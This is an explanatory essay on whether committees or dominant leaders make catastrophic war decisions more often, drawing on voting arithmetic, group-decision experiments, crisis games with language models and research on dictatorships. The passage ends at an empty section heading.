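# Committees and single leaders in decisions for war: which makes catastrophic military errors more often

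## What is being compared and what counts as a catastrophic error

A state goes to war because someone with the authority to commit it decides to use force or to take a risk that ends in force. In some states, a single ruler has that authority. In others, a president or prime minister decides after hearing from ministers, generals and intelligence officers. In still others, a cabinet, a junta or a ruling party's inner committee has to agree. Political scientists and psychologists have studied whether these arrangements differ in how often they lead to military disaster.

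Montesquieu and James Madison defended legislatures of two chambers because each chamber can refuse what the other wants. Critics of committees complain that groups bargain and conform where an individual would act with purpose. Both sides tend to use the word "committee" without separating how many people take part, how good their information is, and whether anyone can stop the leader. A president may consult twenty well-informed people who cannot block the decision, while a junta may consist of two poorly informed officers who can each block the other.

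### Who decides

The decision unit is the person or group whose agreement is enough to commit the state to an action. A dominant leader is a decision unit of one person, who can order military action without anyone else's consent. A committee is a decision unit of several people, none of whom can settle the matter alone. A group that advises a leader but cannot block the leader's choice is not a committee, whatever its official name.

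*Resolve, Accept, or Avoid* (Hermann, Stein and colleagues, 2001) draws the line in the same place. A leader who alone can commit the state's resources, and has not handed that power to advisers, even tacitly, is the decision unit, no matter how many advisers are present. A group is two or more people who deal with one another directly and reach the decision together. Some groups decide by majority and accept that the losers still disagree. Others require unanimity, so members must settle their differences or do nothing. Still others avoid disagreement by agreeing early on whatever a senior member favours. This is close to what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, in which a cohesive group's drive for agreement crowds out critical appraisal. The coalitions of politically autonomous actors described in *Foreign Policy by Coalition* (Hagan, Everts and colleagues) are furthest from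 the lone ruler. One example is a multiparty cabinet whose ministers must consult their parties before committing themselves.

Most governments fall somewhere between the lone ruler and the body that needs everyone's consent, and it can be hard to say where. Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, collected 65 case studies from 31 countries and sorted them into 26 decisions by a predominant leader, 24 by a single group and 15 by a coalition. They chose cases to cover all three types, so the proportions don't show how common each type is. For doubtful cases, they asked whether the advisers could say no to the leader and have their refusal become policy. When Turkey's government decided in 1999 whether to accept the European Union's terms for candidacy, the minister for Cyprus attended the meetings and disagreed with the outcome but could not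 block it. The three party leaders in the room had that power because each could bring down the government.

Historians applying the same test can disagree about who made the decisions. Some hold that Neville Chamberlain ran British policy in the Munich crisis of 1938 and used his inner cabinet to legitimate choices he had already made. Others hold that the inner cabinet decided, noting that it overruled him on the last two of five decisions at the height of the crisis. Outsiders can also misjudge who is deciding during a crisis. In 1979, American officials thought they were dealing with one man, Ayatollah Khomeini, over the hostages in Tehran, but Beasley and colleagues concluded that they faced several factions, none of which could settle the matter. The decision unit can also change during a crisis. In the 2001 dispute over an American aircraft and crew held in China, the same researchers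 counted fifteen occasions when the US government had to make a decision.

Classifying decision units by size also leaves out how open they are to outside pressure, which may matter as much. In an earlier study of 25 countries, two members of the same team found that closed units behaved more extremely and with more hostility than open ones. Closed units included both leaders who ignored their surroundings and tight groups whose members cared most about the group.

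### Errors, bad luck and reasonable gambles

A catastrophic military error is a decision to use or risk force that brings the state losses far greater than any gain, and that information available at the time gave good reason to reject. Miscalculation, a wider and milder term, means starting a crisis or war on false expectations and failing to achieve its aims. In *Bureaucracies at War*, a comparative study of how officials advise leaders, Jost (2024) calculated that states have missed their goals in over half of the international crises they started since 1945. Most of these failures fall well short of catastrophe.

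The clause about information separates bad decisions from bad luck. Suppose an operation has a 70% chance of success, and the state gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or +4, so a government that goes ahead has made a reasonable decision even if the operation fails. Now suppose failure loses the state 100 units. The expected value becomes 7 − 30, or −23, and ordering the operation is a mistake, although it will still succeed seven times in ten and look bold when it does.

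People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and money gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome was no further evidence of the quality of the thinking. They still rated the same choice more favourably when it turned out well. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of it with 692, found the same effect. Historians presumably show this bias too when they judge the decisions behind lost wars.

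The charge of error is strongest where people placed to know gave a specific warning before the decision. Under India's Forward Policy of 1961, for example, Jawaharlal Nehru had military outposts set up on land that China also claimed, partly because he thought China unlikely to retaliate. According to Jost, Nehru's own defence advisers feared that Chinese deployments made the posts impossible to hold, so the warning concerned the assumption that failed. Few cases are this clear. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) objects that reading history this way means treating information as clear and factual, when agencies usually hold incomplete information and interpret it differently. This is a strong objection, because after almost any defeat someone can find a memorandum that predicted it, and a fair judge would also want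 to know how many memoranda predicted victory.

The definition leaves out the opposite mistake, failing to fight when fighting was necessary. That mistake can also ruin a state, and it should be counted as a drawback of any arrangement that makes war harder to start.

### Three obstacles to measurement

Disasters are so rare that even a large difference between leaders and committees is hard to detect. Suppose that dominant leaders make catastrophic errors in 15% of the wars they start and committees in 10%, which would be a large difference in human terms. In fifty wars of each kind, we would expect seven or eight disasters under dominant leaders and five under committees, but chance alone typically shifts such counts by two or three. Researchers therefore count more common events, such as crises that missed their goals or militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force between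 states), and hope that these have the same causes as disasters.

Wars that governments avoided leave few records. If dominant leaders and cabinets each considered a hundred reckless attacks, and the leaders ordered forty of them and the cabinets ten, a list of the resulting wars might contain fifty disasters. The failure rate per war would then be the same for both. The cabinets' advantage would lie in the ninety plans they rejected, which we can know about only where someone kept minutes and an archive opened. Collections of case studies also leave out much of what governments decided. RAND's *Blinders, Blunders, and Wars* sets eight strategic blunders beside four decisions that turned out well, which helps in comparing how leaders reasoned but cannot show how often any arrangement fails, because the researchers chose the ratio of eight to four. The surviving evidence is also stronger for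 single leaders than for groups. Beasley and colleagues note that it is easier to report on a single leader than on what goes on within a group, and their analysts were highly confident in 80% of their judgements about leaders, 70% of those about groups and 67% of those about coalitions.

The third difficulty is that leaders choose how they are advised. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, observe that leaders rely on advisers and also design the advisory process to regulate how much influence advisers have. A leader set on war can stop inviting the doubters. A cautious leader may both keep a strong council and stay out of wars, so strong councils would be correlated with peace even if they had no effect. The cross-national data on crises provide evidence that leaders do choose how they are advised.

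### What a majority adds

The classic argument for letting several people decide is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member judges independently and has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Condorcet proved that the probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

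When a committee decides by majority, adding members makes it right more often if each member is usually right, and wrong more often if each is usually wrong. If five members are each independently right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time (ten combinations, each with probability 0.6³ × 0.4²), exactly four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With twenty-five such members, it is right about 85% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of twenty-five about 15%.

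The weak point is the assumption that members judge independently, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the problem to common causes. Members who have seen the same evidence, or who share the same concepts and methods, tend to be right or wrong together even if they never speak. This would apply to five ministers who have read the same intelligence estimate. If the estimate is sound in two cases out of three, each minister might judge correctly 75% of the time in those cases, but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each minister would then be right 60% of the time overall. A majority of the five would be right 65% of the time, compared with 68% if their judgments were independent. Adding more ministers could not raise the figure above 67%, because a large cabinet with a misleading estimate is almost certain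 to be wrong.

Shared biases do the same damage as shared documents. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which groups were just as susceptible as individuals to several biases that favour force. If such a bias makes each member more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong.

A dominant leader could get the full benefit Condorcet attributed to majority voting without a committee in the strict sense. The leader would have to poll five advisers and always do what most of them recommend, though nothing obliges a leader to do so.

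### What a veto adds

A veto works differently, since it lets one dissenter stop an action that everyone else supports. Suppose an attack would be a catastrophic error and each of five members would wrongly approve it with probability 0.4. If their judgements are independent and all five must agree, the attack goes ahead with probability 0.4⁵, about 1%. If their errors are identical, because they trust the same source or fear the same man, it goes ahead 40% of the time, as it would with one decision-maker. If the five share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, they approve the attack about 21% of the time, twenty times the figure for full independence. This supports Madison's claim, in defence of the American Senate, that the improbability of "sinister combinations" would grow with "the dissimilarity of the two bodies".

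A committee that requires unanimity can fail to take necessary military action. If each of five members independently supports such an action with probability 0.8, all five agree only 33% of the time.

| Whose agreement is needed | Approve a disastrous attack (each member errs with probability 0.4) | Approve a needed action (each member supports it with probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 40% | 80% |
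| Majority of five, independent | 32% | 94% |
| Both of two people, independent | 16% | 64% |
| All of five, independent | 1% | 33% |
| All of five, identical judgements | 40% | 80% |

On these figures, a majority vote among people who judge independently makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single leader. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority prevents about 31 more disastrous attacks in every hundred proposed, but it also blocks about 61 more needed actions in every hundred. If the two sorts of proposal come up equally often, unanimity is better only when a disastrous attack does more than twice as much harm as a missed necessity, which a catastrophic one may well do. The calculation also assumes that people judge the same way under either rule, and Hermann and colleagues cite social psychology research suggesting that the rule changes how a group argues.

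In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis presents a general theory of this kind of obstruction. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required before policy can change. Policy can therefore move only to outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. There are fewer such outcomes when veto players are more numerous, further apart in their preferences, and more united internally. When the set of outcomes is small, large departures from the status quo are impossible. The theory thus predicts stability when there are many veto players, but it does not predict change when there is only one, who may change everything or nothing. Tsebelis had legislation in mind, and his counts of veto players apply to war only if the same actors must also consent to force, since a president who needs two chambers to pass a budget may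 be able to order an air strike without anyone's consent.

Counting the people who must agree is also misleading on its own. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) showed that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones is "absorbed" and changes nothing. A French president from the same party bloc as the parliamentary majority, for example, adds no obstacle. But when François Mitterrand faced a majority of the right, he refused to sign its ordinances and forced it to send the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills. By the same logic, a third member of a war cabinet whose views fall between those of the other two adds no further restraint.

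The theory predicts fewer departures from the status quo, not better judgement. Tsebelis declines to say whether stability is good, since that depends on what is being kept stable. His example is public debt. Other economists and political scientists had argued that divided governments cause deficits. He argues that many veto players preserve whatever level of deficit a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

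In a footnote he adds that the more exact reference point is the default outcome, meaning whatever happens if the players fail to agree. The default is peace while the army is in barracks, but once troops are fighting abroad it is more fighting, so a veto then prolongs the war. If five members of a war cabinet must all consent to a withdrawal, and each would independently support it with probability 0.8, the war continues about two times out of three. An alliance obligation or a standing order to retaliate can make force the default even before any fighting starts.

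## Experiments that set individuals against groups

Leaders choose their own advisers, so the historical record mixes the effect of having a council with the character of the leaders who keep one. Experimenters avoid this by randomly assigning people to decide alone or in a group and giving everyone the same problem. But the experiments are less realistic, because most participants are students or members of the public who meet for an hour or two and risk only a smaller payment.

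### Three biases that favour force

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed well-established errors of judgement and found that all of them favoured hawks. A lone ruler with these biases has nobody to correct them, whereas in a group someone may see the problem differently and speak up.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested that hope with 3,987 participants. Of these, 760 decided alone, and the rest worked in 771 groups of up to five, averaging a little over four members. In 365 of the groups, one member led and the others advised, much like a dominant leader with an advisory group. The other 406 groups were horizontal, with no leader, which made them closer to a committee.

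One task was a choice about 600 lives, based on a puzzle that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1981. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The same choice can be described as one between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. In the 1981 study, 72% of people chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, but 78% gambled when it was about deaths. This willingness to gamble to avoid a sure loss is dangerous in a government that is losing a war, because escalation offers a small chance of recovering everything.

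The second task used a ship sunk off North Korea to test for intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that whoever caused harm meant to. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this bias in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had done so intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped intentionally when the plan benefited it. A government with this bias may mistake an accident at sea for an attack.

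The last task used a trade proposal to measure reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. In an earlier study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated their own government's peace plan less favourably when they believed the Palestinians had written it. Someone who reasons like this can reject a settlement that would have served their side well.

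Neither the hierarchical nor the horizontal arrangement significantly reduced any of the three biases. Hierarchical groups were more sensitive than individuals to the loss framing in the 600-lives task. Diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones, although their members were slightly more likely to disagree at the end.

Adding people to a group does not remove a bias that most of them have. In the 1981 puzzle, 28% of individuals gambled when the wording was about lives saved and 78% when it was about deaths, a gap of 50 percentage points. If five such people voted without talking and the majority decided, the group would gamble 14% of the time under the first wording and 93% under the second, a gap of 79 points. Kertzer's groups did not in general amplify the biases like this, perhaps because their members could talk before deciding. But members would have to persuade one another a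 good deal just to reduce the group's bias to that of one person.

Kertzer and his co-authors limit their conclusion to these types of bias, so it shouldn't be extended to every error a government can make. Their participants were ordinary people who met online, with no staff, no expertise in the subject and no shared history. It isn't clear which way these differences would change the results. Ministers who have worked together for years may find it easier to tell a colleague that he is wrong, or they may have learned that doing so gains them nothing.

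### Why larger groups struck more bargains

Brad LeVeck also worked on a study that favoured groups, *The Democratic Peace and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), in which he and Neil Narang had people play ultimatum games. One side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it rejects, both sides get nothing. Rejection stands for war, which destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so a peaceful division could have left both better off.

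In some games, larger groups voted on what to offer and what to accept. UC Merced's summary of the study, *LeVeck in ISQ* (2018), reports that these groups avoided a breakdown more often than small groups and individuals, even individual foreign policy experts. In the abstract of a talk, MIT Media Lab's *Brad LeVeck* (2015), LeVeck attributes this to more decision-makers producing fewer errors.

The mechanism is averaging. Each person estimates the least the other side will accept, and each is wrong by a different amount. Guesses that are too high offset those that are too low, so the middle of a large group's guesses tends to be closer to the truth than one person's guess.

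Suppose that two sides divide 100 points. Proposers would offer 45 on average, the minimum that receivers would accept averages 35, and both figures vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 10. When one person plays another, the offer falls below the receiver's minimum about 24% of the time, even though the average offer exceeds the average minimum. If each side is instead a group of nine that settles on its median figure, as a group voting by majority on an amount tends to do, the offer falls short only about 4% of the time.

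Voting helps only while the typical person is roughly right. If everyone on the proposing side underestimates the opponent, so that the average offer is 30 instead of 45, bargaining fails 64% of the time between individuals and 81% between groups of nine. Individuals sometimes avoid failure by accidentally making an unusually generous offer, but a group's vote removes those offers along with the unusually low ones.

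LeVeck and Narang used their result to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, arguing that democracies usually involve more people in foreign policy. Blagden (2019), in *Do Democracies Possess the Wisdom of Crowds?*, accepts that a large crowd can estimate a quantity better than a few experts, but argues that the politics of democratic foreign policy undermines this advantage. Narang and LeVeck (2020), in *Stylized Facts and Comparative Statics in (Social) Science Inquiry*, quote two of Blagden's objections. One is that democracies do not necessarily have more policymakers, or more diverse ones. The other is that large groups find it harder to make and carry out decisions because more people can veto them.

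To the objection that some democracies have small inner circles, Narang and LeVeck reply that a theory can start from a broad regularity with exceptions, and can be used to examine the effect of changing one factor while the rest stay the same. This is a fair defence, but the dispute matters little here because the advantage would belong to large decision units under any regime. Blagden agrees that crowd wisdom has implications for strategy whatever the regime type.

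The objection about vetoes is harder to dismiss. Voters in an ultimatum game always produce an offer because the rules turn their votes into one. A cabinet that cannot agree on terms may send no offer, which has the same result as a rejection if a deadline is about to expire. Averaging also helps less when ministers have all read the same intelligence reports.

In *Democracy and War Effort*, a laboratory experiment from 2017, elected leaders chose conflict more often. An elected president has voters to consider but can still be a dominant leader, so it is risky to treat experiments on democracy as evidence about shared decisions.

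### How the voting rule changes the fighting

Most experiments on groups let members talk until they agree, which makes it hard to tell whether the discussion or the decision rule produced the result. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) did not allow discussion. Their 334 participants, recruited through two Californian universities, played either alone or in teams of five whose members voted simultaneously.

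The game begins after a challenger has threatened a defender. A coin flip makes the defender strong or weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender then chooses to concede or fight. If the defender chooses to fight, the challenger must back down or fight as well. If both fight, a strong defender always wins and a weak one always loses, so a weak defender who chooses to fight is bluffing.

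In one of the four versions (game 2), a side that gives way loses 4 points and the other side gains 4. If both fight, a weak defender loses 20 points and the challenger gains 8, while a strong defender gains 20 and the challenger loses 8. Strong defenders should fight, and standard game theory predicts that weak ones will bluff a third of the time. Three-quarters of the defenders who fight are then strong, so a challenger who fights back can expect ¾ × (−8) + ¼ × 8, or −4, exactly what it would lose by backing down. Challengers should fight back a third of the time, so that a weak defender can also expect to lose 4 points whether it bluffs or concedes. These strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given what the other does and draws the right conclusions from what it sees.

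Some teams decided by majority. Others fought unless all five members voted against fighting. The researchers call this second rule unanimity, but "one-vote rule" is a clearer name, because one member can take the team into a fight and the others cannot stop it. This is the reverse of the veto that Madison admired. A government would be following the same rule if it had standing orders to retaliate unless every minister agreed to hold fire.

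| How often each side fought | Standard theory | Individuals | Majority of five | One-vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defender, game 1 | 20% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Weak defender, game 2 | 33% | 32% | 13% | 32% |
| Weak defender, game 3 | 71% | 39% | 24% | 49% |
| Weak defender, game 4 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| Challenger, game 1 | 80% | 72% | 77% | 100% |
| Challenger, game 2 | 33% | 59% | 42% | 92% |
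| Challenger, game 3 | 29% | 34% | 19% | 55% |
| Challenger, game 4 | 67% | 39% | 46% | 85% |

Challengers fought far more under the one-vote rule than under majority rule in all four games. The paper contradicts itself about weak defenders in games 2 and 3. According to the text, they fought less under the one-vote rule than under majority rule, but the table of observed frequencies, the source of the figures above, shows that they fought more.

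Both statements may stem from a real difference between how members voted and what their teams did. Kim and colleagues found that members of weak teams voted to fight less often under the one-vote rule in every game. If members vote independently and with the same probability, the figures for game 2 imply that each voted to fight about 27% of the time under majority rule and about 7% under the one-vote rule. Their teams still fought more than twice as often under the one-vote rule, because any one of the five members could start a fight.

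The worst outcome in this game, and the closest to a catastrophic military error, is a weak defender's bluff that the challenger calls. Multiplying the two fight rates in each game gives its frequency. Averaged over the four games, a weak defender was in a losing fight 26% of the time when individuals played, 22% when majority teams played and 43% under the one-vote rule. The small advantage of majority teams comes from games 2 and 3. In game 4 they did slightly worse than individuals (33% against 29%).

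### Better replies, but no more order

Kim and colleagues also found that teams were more rational than individuals under both rules, meaning that they responded more strongly to the difference in expected payoff between fighting and giving way. In the fitted regression, as fighting went from being worth 10 points less than giving way to 10 points more, the share of individuals who fought rose from about 21% to 81%, and the share of majority teams from about 9% to 86%.

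Teams under the one-vote rule responded to payoffs as strongly as majority teams, but they were much more inclined to fight. When the two options were worth the same, these teams fought 82% of the time, against 52% for individuals and 44% for majority teams. When fighting was worth 10 points less, they still fought about 35% of the time. A team whose voting rule favours fighting can therefore respond more strongly to incentives than an individual and still make damaging mistakes more often.

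The teams did not come closer than individuals to the predictions of game theory, as more rational players might be expected to. In this game's equilibrium, each side fights just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its options. If one side departs from that rate, the other's best reply is to choose the same option every time. In game 2, majority challengers fought 42% of the time, more than the one-third at which bluffing breaks even, so a weak defender's best reply was never to bluff. Majority defenders bluffed 13% of the time, which is closer to that best reply than the individuals' 32% but much further from the theoretical 33%.

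A majority vote strengthens whichever way a team's members lean, as in Condorcet's theorem, and the opposing team adjusts to the result. Kim and colleagues model this as "team equilibrium". Team members have the same interests on average, but each privately sees the payoffs slightly differently. The better fighting looks, the more likely each member is to vote for it. With one adjustable number for how closely members follow the payoffs, the model correctly predicted whether teams and individuals would fight more or less than standard theory says in 21 of 24 cases. Standard theory fitted the data worse than assuming that everyone chose at random with equal odds.

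The experiment has two limitations as evidence about leaders and committees. First, six of the eight sessions with individuals took place over Zoom during the pandemic, while all but one of the eleven team sessions took place in person, so the setting may explain some of the gap between individuals and teams. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two voting rules. Second, teams faced only teams with the same voting rule, and individuals faced only individuals, so the experiment did not test a lone ruler confronting a cabinet, which is common in real crises.

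The researchers also did not test the rule that matters most for the argument about vetoes, under which a team fights only if every member votes to fight. This rule would probably reduce the number of fights, but we cannot work out by how much from arithmetic alone, because people change how they vote when the rule changes, as the weak teams did.

### What discussion does to a group

Real councils talk before they decide, and psychologists have studied the effects of discussion for over sixty years. In his 1961 master's thesis, James Stoner asked people to advise on dilemmas such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a riskier, better-paid one. They answered alone, then discussed each case in a group until they agreed. The groups recommended more risk than their members had on average beforehand, which for a while suggested that groups were generally reckless.

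Later experiments found dilemmas on which discussion made people more cautious. By the time David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research in 1976, psychologists had settled on a more general description, group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already favoured. Members hear new arguments mostly for the majority view, and they don't want to seem lukewarm about what the group values. If this carries over to governments, discussion will strengthen a cabinet's initial leaning, whether towards war or against it. Polarization therefore doesn't make committees more warlike than single leaders in general, but it does make their decisions depend more on their members' initial views.

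A second line of research had results less favorable to groups. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Groups betrayed each other more often than individuals did. The psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler attributed this to fear, because people expect another group to be less trustworthy than another person, and to greed, because it is easier to act selfishly when teammates approve and share the gains.

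This finding also depends on the details. In a review, Kim and colleagues describe a more recent experiment by two of them in which groups of five decided by majority vote, sometimes after an opinion poll among members or a chat. The groups cooperated more than individuals when the temptation to betray was relatively weak. Polls and chats also led members to move towards the option that seemed to be winning. This helps a team act together, but it means that five votes after a discussion may reflect far fewer than five independent judgements.

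Discussion helps most when a problem has an answer that people recognise as correct once they see it. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by David Cooper and John Kagel on a game in which an established firm sets a price or quantity to discourage a rival from entering its market. In one experiment, pairs who had three minutes to discuss each decision understood the rival's incentives better than people playing alone. The pairs also applied what they learned when the payoffs changed, which individuals failed to do. Similarly, a general who has worked out how an enemy will respond to a blockade can explain the reasoning to colleagues. Showing colleagues that they are overconfident is much harder, particularly if the whole group shares that overconfidence.

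In 1996, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer compared the published work on biases in individuals and groups and found no general pattern. Groups could reduce a bias, reproduce it or make it worse, depending on how common the bias was among members, the size of the group, the kind of bias and, above all, how the group reached its decision. The newer experiments on foreign policy fit that conclusion well.

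### Crisis games with language models

Researchers have also begun to run crisis games in which language models replace leaders or teams. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then used language models to simulate the teams' responses. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. Their choices also differed depending on whether a model produced the team's decision directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players.

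The simulated discussions were poor substitutes for real ones. The researchers describe them as having a "farcical harmony", and the choices did not change significantly even when the instructions described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. One model writing several parts is more like one person imagining a meeting than like a committee. The imagined members all have the same blind spots, so a majority of them is hardly more reliable than one member alone.

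Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) matched much more capable ones against each other in simulated nuclear crises. But each model played a national leader alone, with no cabinet for comparison. The simulations therefore provide evidence about how models behave in a crisis, but little about whether a group would behave differently. A useful test would need several separately trained models that can disagree, and a rule that lets their disagreement affect the decision.

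### Why the results conflict

The tasks differed in the kind of mistake people could make. In an ultimatum game, much of the danger comes from individuals misjudging what the other side will accept. They misjudge in different directions, so a vote filters out much of the error. Kertzer's tasks were built around errors that push most people the same way, so groups had little variety of judgement to draw on, and diverse groups apparently had no more of the kind that would have helped. LeVeck's findings that groups did better in one study and no better in the other are therefore consistent.

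It also matters whether a group is choosing an amount or choosing between two options. Someone who wants to offer 30 and someone who wants to offer 60 can compromise. There is often no compromise between attacking and not attacking, so a group that leans slightly the wrong way makes the wrong decision, and a larger group does so more reliably. The Santa Fe Institute describes a mathematical model of such two-way choices by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, in which moderate-sized groups can do better than larger ones when some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose members are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and six questions in ten are easy. One person would be right 70% of the time, a majority of five 72% and a majority of twenty-five only 66%. The largest group does barely better on the easy questions, which five people almost always get right, and much worse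 on the hard ones.

Decisions for war involve both kinds of question. A government may well get a better estimate of a quantity, such as how many divisions the enemy can move in a month, by collecting separate judgements from many people. Whether the enemy will give in after the first strike is closer to a yes-or-no question, and an entire leadership can share the same wishful answer. On such questions, the experiments give little reason to expect much from adding advisers or votes. Giving members a veto might help more, provided that at least one of them does not share the error and is willing to use the veto.

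## Which dictatorships start wars and lose them

Some dictators can order an invasion and stay in power whatever the outcome. Others stay in power only as long as a politburo or a circle of generals tolerates them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared the records of these two kinds of ruler in an article, *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), and a book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014).

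### Who can punish the leader

Weeks sorts dictatorships into four types using two questions. The first is whether people inside the regime can punish the leader, usually by removing him. If no group of insiders can, the regime is personalist. The second is whether the regime's key figures are civilians or soldiers. Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, was a personalist civilian regime, which Weeks calls a boss regime, while Khrushchev's was a machine, her term for a civilian regime whose insiders can punish the leader.

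Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) debated the book with Weeks in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. One reviewer, Alex Weisiger, counted how many country-years (one country for one year) each type covers in Weeks's data for 1945 to 2000.

| Type | Can insiders punish the leader? | Civilian or military | Country-years | Starting disputes, compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilian | 627 | No clear difference |
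| Junta | Yes | Military | 294 | More often |
| Boss | No | Civilian | 548 | More often |
| Strongman | No | Military | 584 | More often, and the most of the four |

Weeks judged how personalist each regime was from answers to factual questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected. The questions included whether high office depended on the ruler's personal favour, whether the ruler personally controlled the security forces, and whether specialists on the country regarded the top party committee as a rubber stamp. Weeks rated a regime as more personalist the more often the answer was yes.

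Insiders who can remove a leader after a defeat may have no vote on the invasion, so they restrain him only if he considers the risk of removal beforehand. A machine can therefore have a leader who gives orders alone but fears his colleagues, which puts it somewhere between rule by a dominant leader and rule by committee.

Weeks argues that leaders and insiders weigh what they would gain by winning, what they would lose in the fighting and in a defeat, and how likely they are to win. A personalist ruler can keep the spoils for himself, pass most of the losses to others and expect to survive a defeat. Flatterers may also persuade him that victory is likely. Civilian insiders in a machine bear some of the losses from a failed war, and they can make the leader bear some too.

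### Who starts disputes

Weeks's main analysis uses directed country pairs, observed each year. Iraq and Iran in 1975 make two rows of data, one recording whether Iraq started a militarized dispute with Iran and the other whether Iran started one with Iraq. The statistical model estimates how the probability that the first country starts a dispute changes with its type of regime, while holding constant other influences on conflict between the two, such as distance, trade and shared interests. Weeks chose pairs because a simple count of each country's disputes would leave these influences out. She also included fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between the units compared.

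A small difference in the yearly risk for each pair of countries can become a large one over a decade. Suppose a machine has a 0.4% chance each year of starting a dispute with each of twenty countries within its reach, and a boss has a 0.8% chance. The probability of starting at least one dispute in a decade is then about 55% for the machine and 80% for the boss.

Weeks found that bosses, strongmen and juntas were all significantly more likely to start disputes than machines or democracies, which did not differ significantly from each other. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the model is right. Hein Goemans, another of the reviewers, warned that using a separate row for each possible target in each year can exaggerate certainty. A dictator with a hundred possible targets contributes a hundred rows every year, all about the same dictator, and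 a model that treats them as separate evidence will give error margins that are too narrow.

Most of these disputes are also far from catastrophic. *Trigger-happy?* (Siverson and Johnson, 2016) covers leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999. Of the 509 who started at least one dispute, 329 started one that involved the use of force, and the others went no further than threats or shows of force. A ruler who often makes threats may do so because they carry little risk, and may be no likelier than other rulers to begin a ruinous war.

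### Why juntas fight although they share power

Juntas get into more conflicts than civilian "machines", although colleagues can remove the leader in both. Weeks attributes the difference to what those colleagues want and believe. Officers learn to see force as a normal tool of policy and to distrust diplomacy, and their services gain from arms programmes and sometimes from war. A leader who must please them may therefore face more personal risk from caution than from aggression.

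Other researchers also find military regimes belligerent but explain it differently. Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006), who used the same four labels, argued that military governments are bad at building stable institutions and start conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued that where violence decides who rules, replacing a leader is dangerous and his survival depends more on how he fares against foreign rivals. They found that military regimes took part in more wars than civilian dictatorships or monarchies.

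Siverson and Johnson tried to tell these explanations apart by measuring how soon a new leader starts a dispute. They reasoned that a leader who wanted a distraction or feared for his own fate would first consolidate his position, while a leader with warlike officers to satisfy would move early. In all three classifications they compared, only military categories were significantly faster than the rest to start disputes, and strongmen were the fastest.

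Only Lai and Slater's juntas were not significantly faster. Siverson and Johnson suggest that officers who must reach a consensus need time to talk. Weeks's juntas were significantly faster, however, so the result depends on which governments count as juntas. Over the years that both data sets cover, Weeks placed 105 leaders in juntas and Lai and Slater placed 50, but they agreed on only 16. If juntas and strongmen are merged into a single military category, the data sets agree on 121 of the 229 leaders classified as military in at least one of them. The evidence that soldiers in government are more warlike is therefore firmer than the evidence about juntas in particular.

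Some studies, including one by Nam Kim (2014), don't find military regimes especially warlike. Mark Peceny and Christopher Butler (2004) instead traced the conflict to personalist rulers with a small circle of supporters.

### Who loses wars, and who loses office

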